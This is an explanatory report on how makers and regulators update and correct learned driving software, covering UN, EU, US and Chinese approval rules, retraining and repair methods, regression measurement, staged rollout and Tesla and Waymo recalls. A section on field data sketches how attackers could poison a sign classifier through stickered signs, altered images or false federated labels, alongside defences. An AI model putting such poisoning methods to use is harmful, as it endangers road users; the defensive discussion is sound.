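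The same package would let makers obtain separate software approvals for new cars and for cars already registered. It also makes clear that makers can extend an approval to cover an update to registered cars after they stop building the model. Type approval was designed for vehicles leaving the factory, but a sign recogniser may need retraining ten years later because road authorities have introduced new signs.

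Germany proposed that the authority granting a type approval should also issue the maker's management certificate, after two authorities that shared the work in one case had trouble with assessment and enforcement. The UK replied that a management system covers a whole company and that the change would have huge consequences for makers that use several authorities. Germany's concern is valid for learned components, because an authority that has never audited how a maker classifies its updates has little basis for trusting the maker's conclusion that retraining left an approval valid.

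### UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving

A driverless car needs more than an update procedure because its software does the driving. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulators adopted Regulation No. 185 (R185) for automated driving systems and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26), which has largely the same content. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US among the supporters.

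R185 is not yet binding. The United Nations (2026) calls it a draft in its formal notice of 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the countries in R185's parent agreement of 1958 object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. GTR 26 belongs to a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the US, China and Canada. It is not binding, and each member decides whether and how to put it into national law. The EU has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which it amended in March 2026.

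*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) summarises the main duties. The system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The maker needs an audited safety management system that covers the product's whole life and extends to its suppliers. The maker must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system presents no unreasonable risk, and support it with simulation, track tests and tests on real roads.

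UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that when the drafts came before the regulators in March, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts rely more on these instruments than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. An authority therefore has no fixed number of misread signs at which it must refuse approval. Instead, it audits the maker's analysis of driving scenarios to check whether the scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). For the sign recogniser, an auditor could ask whether the scenarios include a snow-covered sign at roadworks. This approach suits learned components better than a short fixed test that a maker could train for, but it depends heavily on how well the auditor understands machine learning.

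After approval, the maker must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and driving outside the permitted conditions. If a car misreads a sign and drives at 80 in a 30 zone without hitting anyone, the error does not obviously fall under any of these. The maker might see the error in its own data long before a report is due.

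Sandhu and colleagues report that makers must maintain processes for software updates and be able to disable automated driving remotely. Once disabled, the system must stay off until someone with authority restores permission. This lets the maker contain an error quickly while it retrains the model. A secure update alone is not enough for the new model, because the safety case rests on evidence about the old one.

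Sandhu and colleagues use the heading "prohibition on self-modifying AI", but their framework only assumes that the software does not learn in the vehicle in a way that changes its driving in real time. A prohibition would give an authority a direct ground for refusal, whereas under this assumption the authority would have to argue that the safety case does not hold for a system that changes after testing. That argument is strong, so a maker would find it hard to get such a system approved either way.

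The regulation also leaves open how to treat end-to-end models. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the drafting group first identify the problems and then consider special requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the paper mentions limited insight into the model's decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident. The last two problems would also make field correction harder. For example, a maker that cannot reproduce an error would struggle to show that retraining removed it.

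Regulators expect to interpret much of the text jointly. A guidance document will give examples and explanations for each requirement, and it may be adopted in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### The Commission's proposals of October 2026

At a meeting in Sydney from 6 to 9 October, the European Commission presented candidate amendments to R185 and GTR 26. The most important for learned components is an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. A new type of roadworks sign could mislead every car with the same model version on the day it appears, whereas a worn part in a conventional car usually fails in one vehicle at a time.

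A useful plan would specify in advance who may disable the function, how cars already on the road reach a safe place, and whether the maker can restore an earlier version of the model. Restoring an earlier version is only a partial remedy, because it may not recognise the new sign either and may contain a security flaw that the update removed.

The Commission also proposed explicitly linking monitoring findings to corrective action and a review of the approval. Under R156, the question of approval arises when the maker plans an update. The proposed link would address this weakness, because field data could then call an approval into question even if the software had not changed. Other proposals would divide responsibilities between operators and designers, set measurable criteria for reportable events, and harmonise audits so that authorities can recognise one another's certificates.

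Another proposal would add leading indicators, which measure risky driving before a crash. The Commission tested two of them on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. In pairs of one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly identified the crash about 88% of the time, and the time to collision did so 83% of the time. Both measures are good at detecting dangerous following, but neither would reveal a misread speed limit on an empty road.

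The UK listed drafting problems in the new texts, including a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence" and a lack of provisions on reactivating the system after a fault has cleared. A maker that has disabled automated driving across its fleet will need such provisions. The rules will not change soon, since the drafting group's mandate expects it to produce intermediate proposals by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

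### The UN debate on models that learn in the car

The assumption in R185 follows several years of debate. The international motorists' federation, FIA (2021), argued that regulators should not allow functions that learn while the car is in use, and that inspectors should be able to check throughout a car's life whether it runs valid AI software. When the UN working party on automated vehicles discussed the federation's views in September 2022, the carmakers' association OICA agreed that learning in use should not be allowed. FIA's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records that OICA also supported the working party's view that any new version of approval-relevant AI software needs approval under R156 before release. The US delegate questioned whether AI needed regulation at all.

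Carmakers had little reason to object, because a model that learned separately in each car would leave them with millions of versions to test and defend in court. In May 2023 they also argued, in CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), that existing UN regulations still worked for machine learning as carmakers then used it.

In November 2023 the working party presented a draft resolution on AI with definitions and principles. One principle was that software updates from AI should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. France and Germany wanted the text to be an official document, but Canada and the European Commission later saw no need to endorse something that would keep changing. The working party changed "resolution" to "guidance document" because the text was still immature, and the UN regulators adopted it in June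 2024 as UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024).

The word "significantly" allows the same dispute as R156 does. A maker can argue that a retrained sign recogniser still performs the certified function, while an authority can argue that the change is significant because the recogniser now misreads signs it used to read correctly.

According to UNECE's *AI*, regulators proposed a dedicated working group in 2025 because approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing how makers develop AI. By June 2026 the group had compiled literature, definitions, a list of uses and a set of guiding questions, but had not finished its main product, a reference document, according to UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026). The group had narrowed the document to driving functions, and Canada had suggested adding the risks of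 regression and catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. The regulators extended the mandate by a year, and the group's July 2026 report sets a deadline of June 2027 for a formal document.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system. Authorities would audit how a maker handles data, development, testing, changes and monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs notes that this would avoid both product-specific AI tests and re-approval of model updates. The table compares this proposal with earlier positions.

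| Position | Consequence for a retrained sign recogniser |
|---|---|
| Working party's view, 2022 | It needs approval under R156 before release |
| UN guidance, 2024 | It needs renewed certification if it significantly changes a certified function |
| AI group's reference document, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it | It is a new version that the maker must validate and verify again, with a new assessment and an update under R156 |
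| Dutch proposal, 2026 | It needs no separate approval if the maker's audited processes cover the change |

The Dutch proposal would let makers correct errors quickly, and authorities could not realistically test a new model every few weeks. But the proposal has the same limit as a process certificate under IEC 62443. It would be safer if makers also had to file each new model's test results, so that an authority could intervene when the results got worse.

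### The United States

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no authority approves the vehicles or their updates in advance. No federal standard covers how well a car reads speed limit signs. A carmaker can therefore retrain its sign-recognition model and send the update to every car the same day. But it may not knowingly disable equipment it installed to meet a standard, so an update that switched off a required brake warning light would be illegal.

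Regulators exercise control afterwards, through the law on defects. If a maker determines that a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, it must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days. It must also notify owners and provide a free remedy, which may be an over-the-air update. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative and order a recall. It clarified in a 2016 enforcement bulletin that its authority covers software, including the data that computers use.

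This approach avoids the question of how to treat new weights because the legal test is based on the danger, not on what changed. A model that misreads signs can be defective even if its code has no errors and the maker has never updated it. The weakness is that somebody must first notice the danger on the road. The law is also unclear about retrained models, since a maker may describe one as an ordinary improvement without ever asking whether the old model was defective.

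The US supported GTR 26, but adoption at the UN does not change US law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to begin incorporating all or part of such a regulation, or to notify the UN if it cannot. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA began to revise its voluntary guidance on automated driving. Possible chapters include safety cases, monitoring and improvements after deployment. The comment period runs until July 2027.

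### China

In China, makers must file over-the-air updates before releasing them, under a joint notice that the industry ministry and the market regulator issued in February 2025. An update also needs approval before release if it changes important technical parameters, such as those for safety, or adds automated driving. If an update removes a defect, such as a dangerous fault in a driver-assistance function, the maker must treat it as a recall rather than an upgrade and file a recall plan with the market regulator.

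China's standard for software updates, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and covers much the same subjects as R156. China has moved faster than the UN on automated driving. It published the mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 on 30 July 2026, which according to GlobalAutoRegs applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) reports that China's delegate described the national rules as based on the draft of GTR 26, with additional and more detailed provisions.

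The next table applies the three systems to changes in the sign recogniser. The EU column assumes the strict reading of R156.

| Change | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining improves a speed warning that was not defective | The authority decides whether the approval needs an extension | The maker releases it | The maker files it first |
| Retraining removes a safety defect | The same, and the maker reports its corrective measures | Recall | Recall, with a plan filed in advance |
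| The recogniser now sets the speed of a driverless car | Approval under the rules for automated driving | No federal approval, though some states require permits | Approval |

A maker that sells the same car in all three markets can release a retrained model in the US while it waits for an answer in the other two. Cars of the same type then run different weights in different countries, so an error that drivers report in one market may not exist in another.

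## How is an error in a trained model corrected, and what can the correction break?

To correct a trained model, its maker has to find out why the error happens, change the model or the system around it, and check for new errors. Retraining is the usual remedy when the training data lacked the difficult cases, but it can make the model fail on inputs it used to handle. The maker therefore has to compare the old and new versions case by case and keep the old version ready for use.

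### From a misread sign to its cause

Suppose a car's sign recogniser reads a snow-covered temporary 30 sign as 80. The maker will learn of the error only if something unusual, such as the driver braking or the reading contradicting the map, triggers the car to save the camera image. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo uses a separate model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million miles of autonomous travel. Each trigger catches only certain errors, and comparing the reading with the map would miss this one if the map lacked the roadworks.

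Engineers then reproduce the error by running the saved image through the same model version, with the same code and settings. The car should save the image before cropping and resizing it, since otherwise engineers can't tell whether those steps distorted it. Next, they find the cause.

| Cause | Typical evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Only one car misreads the sign, or its images are blurred | Clean, adjust or replace the camera |
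| Code around the model | The model reads the original image correctly but receives a distorted one | Correct the code |
| Labels | Similar training images carry the label 80 | Correct the labels and retrain |
| Training data | Hardly any training images show such signs | Collect images and retrain |
| Model | The model misreads such signs even in its training data | Use a larger model or a higher image resolution |

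A fault in the code can easily be mistaken for a gap in the data. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted faults that can occur when a developer moves a vision model to a new system, such as swapped colour channels or weights stored in the wrong order. The faulty models kept running and gave plausible answers. An AI agent that could read and edit the weights repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 intact ones unchanged. However, it declared 12 faulty models sound and often found one fault but overlooked a second.

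Fine-tuning a model without first diagnosing the error can damage the model. In the same experiments, fine-tuning all the weights on 500 labelled images lowered the accuracy of intact classifiers by 1.9 to 13 points. Li and colleagues advise engineers to compare the installed model with the original first, which locates most conversion errors directly.

*DriveFoundry* (2026) applies a similar diagnosis to a model that plans a car's path. If the right manoeuvre was missing from the options the model generated, developers add examples of it. If the model ranked the options wrongly, they review the assessments it learned from.

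### Retraining and fine-tuning

If the training data lacked snow-covered temporary signs, the maker collects and labels images of them. It can then retrain the model from the beginning on all the images, or fine-tune it, which means continuing the training from the installed weights $\theta$. Each step changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss $L$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta)$$

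The factor $\eta$ sets the step size. Fine-tuning is much faster, and a few small steps keep the weights close to the old ones. But if the maker fine-tunes only on snow-covered signs, $L$ does not penalise new errors on clean signs.

Mixing in the old images solves this problem, but they can then outweigh the new ones. If there are 500 new images and a million old ones, the new images account for only about 0.05% of the average loss, so the model can keep misreading them with little effect on that average. Showing each new image 20 times raises their share to about 1%. Repeating them much more often could lead the model to memorise these 500 images without learning to read other snow-covered signs.

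Large driving models are also prone to forgetting. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning all their weights on driving data caused a severe loss of earlier abilities. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, preserved more of these abilities, but most models then did worse in rare situations. This is a serious drawback because rare situations are often the reason for a correction. Training on data from several sources reduced the forgetting.

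A retrained model still needs testing in a vehicle. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes track tests with a pedestrian dummy. The original driving model passed safely in one of five runs. One version retrained on failures did so in four, and another, trained by a different method, did so in two. Five runs are too few to rank the methods.

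### Provable repair and other edits to weights

Retraining can alter every weight, while repair methods look for a small change that corrects chosen errors. In an early example, *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a mathematical solver calculates the change.

Such methods usually change a single layer near the output. The earlier layers turn image $i$ into a list of numbers $v_i$, which stays the same. The last layer gives each class $c$ a score, $w_c \cdot v_i + b_c$, and the highest score wins. The solver looks for the smallest total change to the weights and offsets,

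$$\min_{\Delta W,\, \Delta b} \; \|\Delta W\|_1 + \|\Delta b\|_1$$

that satisfies the following condition for every image $i$ in the repair set and every wrong class $c$:

$$(w_{y_i} + \Delta w_{y_i}) \cdot v_i + b_{y_i} + \Delta b_{y_i} \;\ge\; (w_c + \Delta w_c) \cdot v_i + b_c + \Delta b_c + m$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct class and $m$ is a small margin. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures the change this way. If the solver finds a solution, the repaired network is guaranteed to classify every image in the repair set correctly. *WARP* (2026), a method for language models, adds a second set of inputs for which the model's answers must not change. The guarantee does not cover inputs outside these sets, so the model may still misclassify a photo of the same sign taken a second later.

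A tiny example shows how a repair can cause a new error. Suppose the last layer has two inputs and scores two signs, with $s_{30} = v_1$ and $s_{80} = v_2$. The snow-covered 30 sign gives $v = (1, 2)$, so the model reads 80. With $m = 0.1$, the smallest repair is

$$s_{30} = v_1 + 0.55\, v_2$$

The model now correctly reads the snow-covered sign as 30, with scores of 2.1 for 30 and 2 for 80. But it now misreads an 80 sign with $v = (1, 1.5)$, which scores 1.825 for 30 and 1.5 for 80. If the engineer also requires the solver to keep this image classified as 80, with the same margin, the smallest total change grows from 0.55 to 3.1. That larger change may affect still more signs.

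Recent methods handle much larger networks. In *RepTran*, Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) select 472 suspicious weights in a vision transformer, a common type of image network, and search for better values without offering a proof. They compared this with PRoViT, a provable method from 2024 whose purely solver-based version exceeded the 30-minute time limit on five of 18 tasks.

AI agents can also edit a model's weights without retraining it. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) gave agents eight misclassified images per task and asked them to correct that type of error. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) had GPT-6 Astra repair small damaged networks. Astra passed all 59 cases in which the weights alone determined the answer, but far fewer of the cases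 judged on real data it had not received.

| Source | Networks | Repair success | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishimoto and colleagues | About 86 million weights | 74.7% of targeted errors in new images | 1.5% of previously correct images became wrong |
| Ropinski and Kranz | About 11 to 86 million weights | 44–82% of targeted errors, minus the share of other images that became wrong | Overall accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points, averaged over all tasks |
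| Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani | Small networks | 84 of 138 cases, but only 25 of 79 judged on unseen real data | No separate figure |

The percentages in the first row make the repair look better than it is because they refer to groups of very different sizes. In its best result, RepTran corrected 20 of 21 targeted errors but broke 0.9% of about 9,100 correct answers, or roughly 80 images. The repair makes sense only if the targeted errors are much more dangerous than the new ones.

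### Remedies that leave the weights alone

A programmer can add a hand-written rule around the model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a recogniser that runs on a small vehicle computer and identifies 41 types of sign, with a rule based on the minimum physical size of a genuine sign. An engineer can read such a rule and predict its effects, including which small genuine signs it would reject. The maker can also disable the function or narrow its operating range, for instance by ignoring sign readings in heavy snow.

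| Remedy | Effect on the snow-covered sign | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on added data | Can teach the model to read many such signs | Any other answer may change, and it takes longest |
| Fine-tuning | Similar, but faster | Forgetting, or memorising the new images |
| Provable repair | Guarantees correct answers for the chosen images | No guarantee for other images |
| Hand-written rule | Blocks a known type of wrong reading | Also blocks some correct readings |
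| Narrower operating range | Avoids the error if the car detects the snow | The driver loses the function in snow |
| Disabling the function | Stops the wrong reading immediately | The driver loses the function everywhere |

If an error is dangerous, the maker can first disable the function or narrow its range, then retrain the model without time pressure.

### Newly right and newly wrong answers

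Suppose the old recogniser reads 95% of signs correctly and the retrained one 96%. The table shows possible results for a million signs.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 935,000 | 15,000 |
| **Old version wrong** | 25,000 | 25,000 |

The retrained model corrects 25,000 errors and introduces 15,000. Researchers call a newly wrong answer a negative flip and a newly right one a positive flip. The change in accuracy is the difference between their rates:

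$$\Delta\text{accuracy} = \text{PFR} - \text{NFR} = 2.5\% - 1.5\% = 1\%$$

An update with 5% positive and 4% negative flips would raise accuracy by the same amount while making 40,000 correct answers wrong, so average accuracy alone cannot show how much an update breaks. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) defines another measure, the share of previously correct cases that stay correct, which in the table is 935,000 out of 950,000, or 98.4%.

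Measured rates can be much higher. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), Ricci, Biondi and colleagues updated image classifiers to recognise additional classes, as a carmaker might do when a country introduces new road signs. On ImageNet, a large image collection, 9.15% of the images from the old classes were classified correctly before the update and incorrectly after it. In another comparison, the error rate on the old classes fell from 25.6% to 22.3%, yet 6.1% of these images were newly misclassified.

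Developers can reduce negative flips during training. One way is distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old one, often only on inputs the old one got right. Ricci and colleagues combined this with a method that keeps a wide margin between old and new classes. The combination cut negative flips from 9.15% to 6.02% on ImageNet and from 14.04% to 9.26% on CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset. One variant reached 6.09% on ImageNet with almost no change in overall error. Averaging the answers of several models also reduces negative flips, but the car then has to run all of them.

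According to *RAGFlip* (2026), earlier researchers proposed mixing the old and new weights:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

A small $\alpha$ keeps the model close to the old version but may leave the snow-covered sign uncorrected. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises another approach, in which developers set a limit on the negative flip rate and look for the best model within it.

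New errors may be concentrated in a few types of sign. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) examined methods for cleaning poisoned image classifiers, including sign recognisers. Some methods caused large losses in only a few classes, and different methods usually damaged different ones. A maker should therefore count negative flips separately for each sign, country and weather condition. It should also weigh them by their consequences, since misreading a 30 sign as 80 matters more than misreading an 80 sign as 30.

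Predicting which answers an update will break would save effort. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that there is no universal signal for this in language models. Until someone finds a reliable signal for image models, makers have to run both versions on the same images to find those answers.

### Testing, staged release and the way back

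The maker tests the new version on the saved failure, on new images of snow-covered signs kept out of training, and on cases the old version handled. The maker then has to test the complete function, because better recognition can lead to worse driving.

*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Cong and Luong, 2026) compared detectors at low and high image resolution in several driving systems. Where the higher resolution changed the quality of the driving decision, it made the decision worse in 34–62% of cases. In one scene, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution, but the system misjudged the bus's position and braked hard although the vehicle's path was clear. The weights were the same at both resolutions, so these figures do not measure the effect of retraining, but any change in perception can lead to the same problem.

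The problem is harder if one network passes internal numbers to another, because retraining can change what those numbers mean. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) placed a small translation layer between an updated perception network and an unchanged driving network. In the hardest test, this preserved more than 91% of the driving score and took 0.91 hours instead of 22.18. The drop in score could still reflect dangerous errors.

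Before the new model controls anything, it can run in shadow mode, where it processes live images but its output does not affect the car. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes how Tesla does this after retraining and testing a network. In the example with a million signs, the two versions would disagree on 40,000 to 65,000 of them, depending on how often they make different mistakes on the same sign. People could find all 15,000 new errors by checking only those images. Shadow mode is less informative for a driverless car because it cannot show what would have happened after a different manoeuvre.

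The maker then releases the update to a small group of cars. If the new version causes one dangerous misreading a day per 1,000 cars, a first group of 1,000 cars would produce about one a day, while an immediate release to a million cars would produce about 1,000. The group has to encounter the conditions that matter. For example, a release in Spain in July would not test the update in snow.

Each car should keep the old model and its matching code and settings, so that it can return to them without a download. UN Regulation No. 156 requires a fallback only for failed updates, but a worse model can install without error. The maker therefore has to decide in advance what will trigger a return to the old model, such as a doubling in the number of times the model's output conflicts with the map.

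Rolling a model back to an old version can conflict with security, because many devices block older software to stop attackers from reinstalling a version with known flaws. The maker can avoid this conflict by releasing the old weights under a new version number, with the current security fixes.

### Field data as a route for poisoning

A maker that retrains on images from its customers' cars lets outsiders influence the next model. *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (2026) describes a sign classifier that learns from whether drivers stop, slow down or maintain speed, and assumes that drivers react correctly 95% of the time. An attacker could repeatedly drive past a stop sign with a certain sticker on it without stopping, and such a classifier might then learn that stop signs with this sticker do not require a stop.

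Gupta and Passerone note that a targeted attack on training data can succeed with a few carefully chosen samples, and that attackers can also intercept data on its way to the maker. A rare road sign is especially vulnerable because a few false images can form a large share of its training data.

Checking the labels does not stop every attack. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes an attack that alters the training images themselves and significantly reduces the resulting model's accuracy. The paper also proposes a defence applied during training. In federated learning, cars train locally and send model updates instead of images, so the maker has no images to inspect. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) reports that false labels in some vehicles reduced the shared model's accuracy, although an attacker may not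 know which vehicles to target.

Provenance checks use records of where each image came from and what happened to it. A car can sign an image together with the time, place and software version, and the maker can record who labelled it and when anyone changed it. This blocks uploads from fake cars and reveals later alterations. If the maker discovers a compromised car or labeller, it can find all the affected images and every model trained on them.

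A valid signature does not make an image suitable for training. A genuine car can photograph a road sign that someone has altered and attach a valid signature to the image. The maker can limit how many images each car contributes, compare images of the same road sign from different cars, and have people label samples without knowing how the driver reacted. It should also keep a test set that field data cannot change.

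Mathematical limits on the damage are possible but still weak. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) fine-tuned part of a steering model on new video and calculated how large its error could become if an attacker had changed some of the labels. The guaranteed limit on the error rose with the number of samples that could have been poisoned. The guarantee therefore needs a credible upper bound on how many samples an attacker could alter, and provenance checks can help justify that bound.

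### Small devices and isolated plants

A device may have too little storage to keep two versions of a model. The gas-pump classifier, with about 36,600 weights, needs 146 kilobytes if each weight takes four bytes. A controller with 256 kilobytes of storage could hold one copy but not two, so it would have to overwrite the old model during an update. If each weight took one byte, both copies would fit in 73 kilobytes.

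Bandwidth and power are also limited. A complete firmware update replaces all the software. *Integration of TinyML and LargeML* (2025) explains that a partial update changes only certain layers or weights, which saves data traffic and power. *What changes after deployment?* (2026) describes methods that adjust only a network's offsets or its most important weights. The 472 weights that RepTran changes would fit into about 4 kilobytes, including their positions. After a partial update, the controller still has to verify the complete model, because applying a correct update to the wrong base version produces a model that nobody has tested.

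If power fails during the update, the device needs a safe point from which to continue. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (2026) compares two methods for devices with very little energy. Restarting an interrupted update took about 67.5 millijoules with one method and 2.5 with the one that saves its progress.

Compression can also change a model's answers. Suppose a recogniser is shown a 30 sign. It adds two weights of 0.34 to get a score of 0.68 for 30, and uses a single weight of 0.66 as the score for 80, so it correctly reads 30. If the developer rounds the weights to one decimal place, the scores become 0.6 and 0.7, and the recogniser reads 80. Real compression is finer, but it can still reverse close decisions. Rounding can also undo a provable repair that has a small margin. The maker therefore has to test the compressed file on the type of device that will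 run it, and count regressions by comparing it with the compressed old version.

In a plant without an outside connection, someone has to bring in updates and take out the evidence of errors by hand. The supplier gets no automatic reports, so the plant has to store the vibration recordings around each missed fault or false alarm and decide which ones may leave the site. A technician can bring the new pump classifier on a memory card, check its signature and run it first on a pump that has a standby unit. The card with the previous version should stay on site, because getting that version from the supplier again could take days.

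## What have recalls of driving software shown?

A maker can install corrected driving software in thousands of vehicles within days, but in several recalls similar errors occurred after the correction. In the best-documented case, Waymo's robotaxis kept passing stopped school buses after Waymo had updated every affected car. The most detailed records are American, because the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, publishes the defect reports that makers must file.

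### Four recalls compared

The next table covers four recalls with usable timelines. The time to remedy starts at the first event in the defect report or, for Tesla, at the start of the federal investigation.

| Recall | Vehicles | How the error came to light | Time to remedy | Remedy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, driver misuse of Autopilot (December 2023) | 2,031,220 | NHTSA investigated 11 incidents | 28 months until the first cars received it | Software with more alerts and checks on the driver | 20 crashes in updated cars by May 2024 and a federal review |
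| Waymo, school buses (December 2025) | 3,067 | Waymo's monitoring, cameras on buses and a news video | 56 days | New software | More violations and a federal review |
| Waymo, flooded roads (May 2026) | 3,791 | One robotaxi drove on towards deep water | Same day, for an interim measure | Limits on where and when cars drive | Final remedy still in development when Waymo filed the report |
| Waymo, freeway roadworks (July 2026) | 3,871 | At least 13 robotaxis entered roadworks | 79 days | Limits on freeway driving, then new software | Freeway driving resumed from 25 June |

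Waymo, which owns its cars, installed the school-bus correction in all of them in 12 days. Tesla's update took longer to deliver because customers own the cars. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) lists 1,917,593 updated cars, or 94%, in July 2024. The 2026 edition lists 2,007,492, or 98.8%, two years after the recall. These percentages don't measure how well the new software works.

Some other recalls had different causes. Cruise recalled 950 robotaxis in November 2023 after one hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, misclassified the impact as a side collision and dragged her while pulling over. Waymo recalled 672 robotaxis in June 2024 because one had driven into a utility pole, and it corrected its software and maps. In China, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7 cars in September 2025 because their motorway assistance could fail to recognise or handle extreme situations. Xiaomi corrected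 the defect with an over-the-air update.

A recall can also come long after the correction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns collisions with gates and chains. It covers 1,212 vehicles with software older than the corrected release of 7 November 2024, and Waymo filed it six months after that release.

### Tesla corrected the supervision, not the driving

Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control, and the driver has to supervise it at all times. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas that were using automatic steering. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as controls that may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but recalled the cars to resolve the investigation.

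NHTSA's analysis of Autopilot crashes, reproduced in autoevolution's *NHTSA opens recall query into Tesla Autopilot safety concerns following software update*, includes 211 in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle, killing 14 people. These crashes were often severe because Autopilot could not detect or plan for the obstacle and the driver was not paying attention. Tesla's remedy addressed only the driver's inattention, by making some warnings larger, monitoring drivers more strictly and suspending Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored the rules.

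In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, which is a review of whether a remedy is adequate. The agency set out its concerns the next month in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

- It knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy.
- With the cabin camera covered, its test centre found no difference between old and new software in how the warnings to the driver began.
- One of the five measures was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change the setting while driving.

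The 20 crashes are the weakest of the three findings because NHTSA did not yet know how many miles people had driven with the remedy installed, and it asked Tesla for that figure. The other two do not depend on mileage and show that installing the update did not put every measure into effect.

NHTSA also asked why Tesla had left two related updates out of the recall, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and one for collisions in turning lanes. The recall documents therefore omit some of the corrections Tesla made to how the cars drive.

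### Restrictions came before corrections

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and continued. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep its cars away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding. In May, it was still developing a final remedy, and NHTSA told it to supply a description of it. The restriction reduced the danger immediately, but a car that met unexpected water on a permitted road could still drive into it.

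The roadworks case shows that a first measure can be too narrow. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six robotaxis that drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix in April. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with construction under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and addressed the root causes.

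The software installed between 16 and 29 June recognises roadworks better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in a work zone. Slowing down reduces the danger before the software has confirmed a work zone, so it helps even when recognition is imperfect.

### How an update taught Waymo's cars to pass school buses

In the US, drivers must normally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had a function to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that, after this change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could determine that it was in the way and drive on.

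This was a regression. The function for priority vehicles already existed, but it produced this behaviour only in combination with the new predictions. A test of prediction accuracy alone could have missed the problem, because the danger arose from how another part of the software used the predictions.

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event in which one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after media reports about a robotaxi in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while examining a rise in such events. On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November.

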